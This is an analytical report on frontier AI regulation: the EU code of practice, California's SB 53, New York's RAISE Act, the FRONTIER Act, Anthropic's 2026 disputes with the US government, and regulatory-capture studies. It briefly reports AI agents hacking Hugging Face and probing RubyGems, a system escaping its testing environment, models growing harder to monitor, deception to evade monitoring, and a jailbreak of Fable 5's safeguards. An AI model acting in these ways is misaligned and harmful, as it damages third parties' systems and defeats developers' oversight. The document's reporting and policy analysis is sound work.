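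The companies did better on copyright. The second draft would have required providers to carry out "due diligence" on data they got from others, while the third required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about it. The third draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to limit the risk of infringing output. Judging by what they fought for, the companies cared more about access to training data than about avoiding safety tests. This is unsurprising, since the leading companies already did safety tests of some kind, while the copyright rules threatened the material they build their products from.

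Serious-incident reporting is the third main safety provision. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the final code adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither makes it entirely clear how bad an incident has to be to require reporting, and companies and officials were arguing about that within weeks of the first enforcement.

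### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty the code gives signatories, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

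xAI's choice is awkward for anyone who thinks that companies sign safety rules because they do a lot of safety research. It had published little such research, yet it accepted the chapter on safety and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. Perhaps the safety chapter was cheap to follow, or perhaps xAI's owner, who has worried publicly about AI for years, liked it.

The Commission offers signatories something very close to regulatory goodwill. It says in its *General FAQ* that they "benefit from increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders" because they are open about how they comply. They also get continuing access through a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Companies get both by signing, whether or not they have published alignment research.

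### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's enforcement powers, which include restricting a model's access to the European market, took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the time, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

On August 24 the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been very cooperative before then. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he saw the change from the companies' side. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

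Enforcement soon focused on the summer's hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

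A week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack, but not a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. The wording of the law allows such a reading. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

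OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which concerns alignment as much as security. By early December officials were assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*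 (Stanciuc, 2026).

There is little public sign that Anthropic's research record earned it more patience from regulators than OpenAI received. Both companies had signed the code and volunteered documents, and both got the same follow-up questions. This is only one episode, and the Office could hardly overlook break-ins at real organizations, whoever had caused them. Still, the "increased trust" that the Commission promised signatories evidently does not last long after a serious incident.

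The two companies are also under scrutiny partly because they disclosed their incidents. An open letter described by Uuk urges the EU to develop the ability to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. If the AI Office relies on self-reporting but scrutinizes companies more closely when they report incidents, it will discourage others from reporting.

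### From a vetoed bill to California's SB 53

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks like Anthropic's. Legislators then had a template for a law that the industry could not easily call unworkable.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, used parts of that template. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. The bill also went well beyond what companies had promised by prohibiting them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

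OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Musk supported it. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments that would drop a proposed state agency and generally penalize companies after harm had occurred instead of for inadequate plans beforehand. In August the legislature removed the agency and narrowed the penalties, and Wiener said the amendments addressed core concerns that Anthropic and others in the industry had raised. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it wasn't certain.

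The SB 1047 amendments are about as direct a record of company influence as American AI law offers. Anthropic asked for changes, the text changed within weeks, and the bill's author named the company. The public may have lost some protection, because a state has less power over a company it can fine only after a disaster or when one is imminent. But the amendments also removed objections that might have defeated the bill. Anthropic's support did not save it, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

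He then asked a group of academics to recommend an alternative, and exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. It does not ban the release of risky models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. A company that breaks the law or its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

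Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and said the bill would formalize what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or had a testing agreement with CAISI. The final law has a narrower provision that lets state officials accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of the state's incident reports. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill. Before passing it, the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits, which industry had resisted in earlier bills. As a result, a company must say how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to pass an assessment.

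### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter bill and ended up with a law close to California's. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticized it at the time as too broad and worried that companies might face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches.

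In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced much of its text with language from California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some requirements of its own, including a new office to oversee developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act and called for a federal law.

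Other states are following. In August 2026 Caleb Knapp, a policy manager at the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wrote in Fortune that Illinois had just enacted a law that builds on California's and New York's. Knapp argued that these states were creating a national standard in practice, and that fears of 50 conflicting sets of rules bore "little resemblance to reality".

### The FRONTIER Act

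Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want to set that standard in federal law. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its main provisions as transparency, audits and the overriding of state laws. The draft would let the federal government halt a state's lawsuit against an AI company by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Whitford's *US House AI proposal draws tepid congressional response* (2026) reported that House leaders did not embrace the draft and that outside critics began to organize against it.

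In July they introduced a revised version, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which takes much of its content from California's SB 53. It defines catastrophic risk as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Its list of what a framework must contain follows California's nearly item by item. Company practice has therefore reached a federal bill indirectly, through California's law, and its origins are easy to miss.

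The bill does add outside checks, which is where it departs most from what companies do voluntarily:

| | Company's own framework | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Company chooses them | Company chooses and publishes them | Company chooses and publishes them, subject to minimum federal requirements |
| Changes to the text | At any time | At any time, but the company must publish its reasons within 30 days of a major change | Same as SB 53 |
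| Outside checks | Optional | Company must describe how it uses them | Yearly audit, plus assessments by licensed bodies for the largest developers |

The yearly audit would test whether a company had followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other. The licensed bodies would have the harder job of judging whether the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A body could lose its license if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of losing a license would give these bodies a reason to be strict that auditors paid by their clients often lack.

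Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI regulation, wrote in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill was better than the earlier draft but still needed major changes.

Companies' positions on the FRONTIER Act are harder to establish than on the state laws. The sponsors' announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), quotes only members of Congress. Scott Peters credits "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improvements to the draft, and Erin Houchin points to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, but neither mentions a company's research.

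Anthropic's clearest response is the competing draft that leaked in October. Its threshold for blocking a model uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. The Act came first, so Anthropic may have copied Congress, or both may have copied California. A reader who saw only the company's draft and a later federal law might easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic was the source of the figures.

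The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### Binding a promise or freezing a standard

A law that copies company practice can benefit the public, because a company can weaken a voluntary framework when a competitor pulls ahead. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed SB 53. It warned that companies with more powerful models would be increasingly tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure, and said that a law would hold everyone to the same minimum. On this view, the law is useful even though the leading companies already do what it requires, because it obliges them to continue if they later want to stop.

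SB 53 does not bind companies to all of their safety commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Two months later it dropped the commitment to act alone from the voluntary policy, which SB 53 had never made binding. A careful company will put only the minimum in the document that can get it fined and keep its more ambitious commitments in the voluntary one, so a law of this kind probably won't bind companies to their strongest promises.

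The provisions that failed in the American bills are evidence for the less flattering reading. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models, but neither ban became law. No company had agreed to let a state decide which models were too risky to release. SB 53 also lost its audit requirement. The requirement to publish a framework, which the leading companies already did, survived every time. We would expect this pattern if companies could veto anything that would change their behavior.

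We would also expect cautious governors to favor duties that several companies already fulfill, because those are easier to defend as practical. Newsom and Hochul had reasons to avoid driving a growing industry out of their states, whatever any one company told them. The chairs of the EU code didn't answer to voters or work for the companies, and the code kept outside evaluation despite industry's objections.

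There is less evidence that leading companies used these laws to burden small competitors. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt any developer that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. Large companies with less developed safety programs, such as Meta and xAI, had the most to change. Anthropic gains an advantage if the laws cost those companies more than they cost Anthropic, but requiring more change from companies with weaker safety programs is also roughly what a safety law is supposed to do.

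The laws are fairly favorable to alignment research. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. Without that exception, a company could reduce its legal exposure by not looking for deception. The EU code also requires every signatory with an advanced model to assess loss of control, which gives them some need for people who can measure it. However, none of these rules requires a company to spend more on alignment research, and a company could comply with quite a small team.

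The FRONTIER Act could make safety rules harder to strengthen later. It would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending at which the rules begin to apply, but not lower them. Models of a given ability get cheaper to train every year, so dangerous ones could fall below those thresholds, and the department would be unable to bring them back under the rules. A state that noticed the problem could fix it today, but only Congress could do so if the federal standard replaced state laws on catastrophic risk, as the sponsors intend.

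## Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 as a case study

Anthropic is a good test of whether a reputation for safety protects an AI company from its own government, because it had published safety research for years, had signed one of the first two American testing agreements and already supplied the military. Yet between late February and mid-June 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a national security risk, the administration removed a newly appointed official who had once worked there, and the Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to take its two most powerful models offline.

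### The Pentagon talks

Most of what the public knows about the first dispute comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of which neither side contests. U.S. intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would kill without a human making the decision. The Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk.

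In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei defended them in a January email to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, writing that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail.

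The argument seems to have had some effect. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" and that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were somewhat inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that the military needed it.

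Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. He made the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

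Under the signaling model, Anthropic's refusal should have marked it as a careful company because the refusal was expensive. The company later estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship. Refusing at such expense is better evidence of sincerity than publishing any number of papers. But a signal earns goodwill only from officials who want the quality it reveals, and Hegseth wanted a supplier that would let the military decide how to use its product.

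### Burns, Mythos and a divided government

The distrust may have extended to Anthropic's former employees. Collin Burns, who directed CAISI for four days in April, had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Only the Post's account gives a specific reason. If that account is right, Burns lost the job because he had worked at a leading safety laboratory, experience that would normally be a good qualification for running a testing agency.

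Other parts of the government were seeking to work with Anthropic that month. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos's hacking abilities before offering the model to anyone outside the company. On April 17, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA started using the model at about that time. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Claude only weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then telling two courts that Anthropic was a security risk.

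These agencies probably wanted a model that could find software flaws before an enemy did, and would have wanted it from any American company, though they may have trusted Anthropic more than Hegseth did. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, the military itself kept using Claude and relied on it heavily for targeting in Iran.

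### The June 12 order

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that stop it from answering certain questions, including some on hacking and biology. Three days later, at about 1 p.m., officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Axios account repeated in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

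Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the immediate problem to be a jailbreak, meaning a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this legal power before. Other experts questioned whether the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and the models aren't shipped abroad.

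A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before its release and received approval to deploy it. That person had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits with Transformer's report that CAISI had apparently tested both models. If the source is right, Anthropic had satisfied the Commerce Department's own testers, but the department's head still recalled the model three days after launch.

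Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that this covered more than 100 American institutions, and quoted Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Lutnick removed the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to American organizations for the time being, according to an Anthropic statement summarized by MLex (2026).

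Anthropic's technical fix was modest: a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, as The Free Press Journal reported. The company also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the order is hard to defend on technical grounds, but the quotation comes from Anthropic.

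Safety expertise probably helped Anthropic more in settling the dispute than in preventing it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, which reduced friction. It also reported that Anthropic was helping the government work out a policy for similar cases. Anthropic gained this valuable policy access because it was the first company to have a model recalled.

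### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Commentators suspected from the start that the administration was targeting Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written soon after the order, noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Then, on the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI announced it would limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

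| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties | Made a request |
| When | Three days after Fable 5's public launch | Before general release |
| Who could use the model at first | Nobody from June 12; approved US organizations could use Mythos 5 from June 26 | Partners approved by the government |
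| Wider access | Fable 5 returned on July 1 | OpenAI expected it within weeks |

The comparison with OpenAI weakens the idea that the administration singled out Anthropic in June. OpenAI hadn't fought the Pentagon and had announced its own deal to supply the military at about the time Hegseth cut Anthropic off, yet it still couldn't release its new model freely. The simplest explanation is that officials had come to fear models with strong hacking abilities, whoever made them.

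Anthropic did get harsher treatment than OpenAI. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the government can ask a company to delay a launch but must take more drastic action once the model has been released. Officials may also have restrained OpenAI partly to show that they weren't persecuting Anthropic. GPT-5.6 has no bearing on the events of February and March, when the Pentagon designated only Anthropic.

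OpenAI also has a substantial safety research record, so the June events don't show how the government would treat a company without one.

### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. The courts have disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had dropped most of its argument that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models" because of the company's criticism and its hostility in the press. Lin concluded that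 the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

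Katsas's reasoning challenges the expectation that alignment research will win officials' trust. A company that is good at alignment and has strong views about what its model shouldn't do is the kind of company that could build in a refusal its customer never sees. Fortune (2026) reported that the government's lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them. Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, which Jack Clark had described to Congress, gives that worry some support. But the argument applies equally to every other AI supplier, and the Pentagon kept buying from them.

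For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in effect. In September the Pentagon expected to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing mainly that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

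The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, civil liberties groups and the technology industry's main trade associations. The company's safety reputation does not explain most of this support. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, which is reason enough to support Anthropic whatever they think of its research.

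### Why it happened

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms best explains the designation's timing. The company's limits had caused no trouble for about two years, until the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove them. The D.C. Circuit also treated the refusal as the reason for the determination in an April order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, so the refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. It explains the Commerce Department's June order even less.

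Partisan hostility helps explain the severity of the government's response. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, had already accused it of seeking regulatory capture. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei blamed the dispute on the company's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation, and its refusal to drop its limits. Burns's removal, if the Post has the reason right, is hard to explain otherwise. However, the same administration had given Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025, when the company's politics were no different, so it seems that a dispute was needed to set off the hostility.

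Sincere concern about security explains the June order much better than it explains the designation. Officials had a specific report of a way to bypass the safeguards. They also restrained OpenAI, and they lifted the controls within 18 days, after Anthropic had responded. The Washington Examiner reported another concern, that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. However, the government never published its reasons, and dozens of security experts thought it was overreacting. The Pentagon's security concern looks weaker because Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military only days before calling it a threat, and the four-page memo justifying the designation was dated March 2, after he had announced it.

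The jailbreak report came from Amazon. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* says that Anthropic confirmed Amazon researchers had found the method, and that the Wall Street Journal reported Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon builds competing models, so it could have been using a safety finding against a rival. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude, so it would lose money from a shutdown. Reporting a flaw in a powerful model is also what a responsible company should do. Whatever Jassy's motive, Amazon's safety research led the government to act against Anthropic, and it did so faster than any of Anthropic's own research had influenced the government.

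Other critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature", though he also called the order a significant escalation in the politicization of AI. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) said that Anthropic had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously, and that "the government was listening".

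This criticism has considerable merit. Anthropic said publicly in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and two days before the order, Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential" used the model to argue for powers to block dangerous systems. An official who believed all of this would naturally panic at news of a jailbreak. But the critics overstate how closely the order matched what Anthropic had asked for. Amodei's proposal included outside testing and protections against political favoritism, whereas Anthropic got a private letter with no published standard, a few hours after a phone call. The White House was also already worried about such models before Amodei's essay appeared, as its June 2 executive order shows.

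LeCun's argument does expose an ambiguity in the first link of the chain, where research makes a company credible. Officials can believe a company's warnings about its models without trusting the company with them. Anthropic seems to have done very well at convincing officials of the danger and much less well at earning their trust. A paper that shows a model scheming or hacking is good evidence of danger, but an official may not conclude from it that the company that published it deserves more freedom.

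The most plausible account is that the contract dispute triggered the designation and political hostility made it much harsher, while the June order came mainly from a real but poorly examined fear about hacking. The explanation for the June order is fairly tentative because the government hasn't released its evidence and most of the detailed reporting relies on people close to Anthropic.

### What one company's case can show

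Anthropic's strong safety record did not protect it from the US government, and this one case is enough to refute the claim that such a record reliably protects a company. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a strong record improves a company's chances, because nobody knows what would have happened to Anthropic without one. The controls might have lasted six months instead of 18 days. Or Anthropic, if it had been less committed to safety, might have signed the Pentagon's contract and avoided the first dispute.

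The case also suggests that regulatory goodwill doesn't transfer well between offices or officials. In April, one White House team was discussing cooperation with Anthropic while the White House reportedly removed an official for having worked at the company. CAISI's scientists evidently couldn't overrule a cabinet secretary, so a research manager who hopes good papers will protect a company would need to consider which officials would read them and how much authority those officials have.

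Comparing administrations is harder because their circumstances differed. Anthropic signed its testing agreement under President Biden and had no comparable fight with his government, but it had no model like Mythos then, and the Biden administration never demanded that it drop its limits on military use. Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were good enough for a large contract in 2025 and very bad by March 2026, so a change of president can't be the whole explanation.

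The effect of Anthropic's research is also impossible to separate from everything else that made the company conspicuous. While it was publishing alarming findings, it also lobbied for regulation, refused a military contract and had one of the strongest models in the world. Google DeepMind has published alignment research for years and been less combative in public, so it would make a useful comparison if it ever refused an important Pentagon request.

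## Interviews, document reviews and the charge of regulatory capture

Some people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture think the companies want strict safety rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow, while others think they want weak rules or none. Safety research could help with either plan, since companies could cite a frightening result to argue for a strict law or promise to keep studying the problem to argue for waiting. The first accusation gets more attention in public debate, but researchers who interviewed experts and reviewed news coverage found much more evidence of worry about weak rules.

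### What 17 interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how industry influences American AI policy. Kevin Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer; five with academics and other researchers; six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation; and four with people at think tanks in the EU and Britain. The team didn't approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

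Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways that companies influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI and whether any were missing. Two of the co-authors then coded the transcripts separately. These are the channels that interviewees named most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials toward certain problems, standards and measurements | 15 |
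| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who in turn influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Sharing information selectively or withholding it | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to people they see as important | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |

The counts show which channels experts considered important, but not how often companies use each one or whether it works. The table probably also prompted experts to mention channels they would otherwise have forgotten. Information overload, the flood of technical material that worried Wendy Wagner, isn't among the six.

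Safety research could work through several of these channels. A company engages in agenda-setting if it invents a test for dangerous abilities and officials adopt it as the standard measure. If it pays for outside safety research, it might influence the academics who advise governments. But Wei and colleagues asked about industry influence in general and didn't count safety research separately, so 15 out of 17 doesn't measure how many experts think safety research is a lobbying tool.

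Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The majority feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other said such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

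The first of those reasons no longer holds. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing and had made a profit for two quarters in a row, so it now had something to protect. The second still has some force, because the cost of writing a safety framework won't keep out a start-up that already can't afford to train a frontier model.

One interviewee, the former congressional staffer, predicted that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into regulation, which would cost them little and force competitors to operate "at that level". Consistent with this prediction, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 nineteen months later, partly on the ground that the bill formalized what leading companies already did.

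### What 100 news articles show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and ignoring existing laws, and then looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025.

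Two people read each article and noted the mechanisms they saw. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles. Their choices partly overlapped for 44 and did not overlap at all for the remaining 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which is a reasonable way to produce final labels, but the initial disagreement suggests that capture is hard to recognize even with a list of definitions.

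The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 89 of the articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and evasion of existing law. Companies disregarded laws on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition in 17% of the articles and interpreted them in their own favor in 14%.

The numbers depend a good deal on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of articles from Reuters. The forum articles were chosen because they concerned capture, so they can't show how common lobbying is. Reuters may have underreported it, since much lobbying happens out of journalists' sight.

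Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments people used to justify companies' actions. They found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 groups. The most common, in 16% of all the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came next at 15%, and appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12%. None of the 11 is that AI is so dangerous that only a few careful companies should build it. We would expect to find that argument if companies were mainly using fear to shut out competitors.

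Two of the less common arguments are more closely related to safety research. One is that lawmakers don't understand the technology and that companies are better placed to find its problems. The other is that AI needs rules, but preferably voluntary pledges and industry codes. A company with a large safety team can make both arguments more convincingly than one without.

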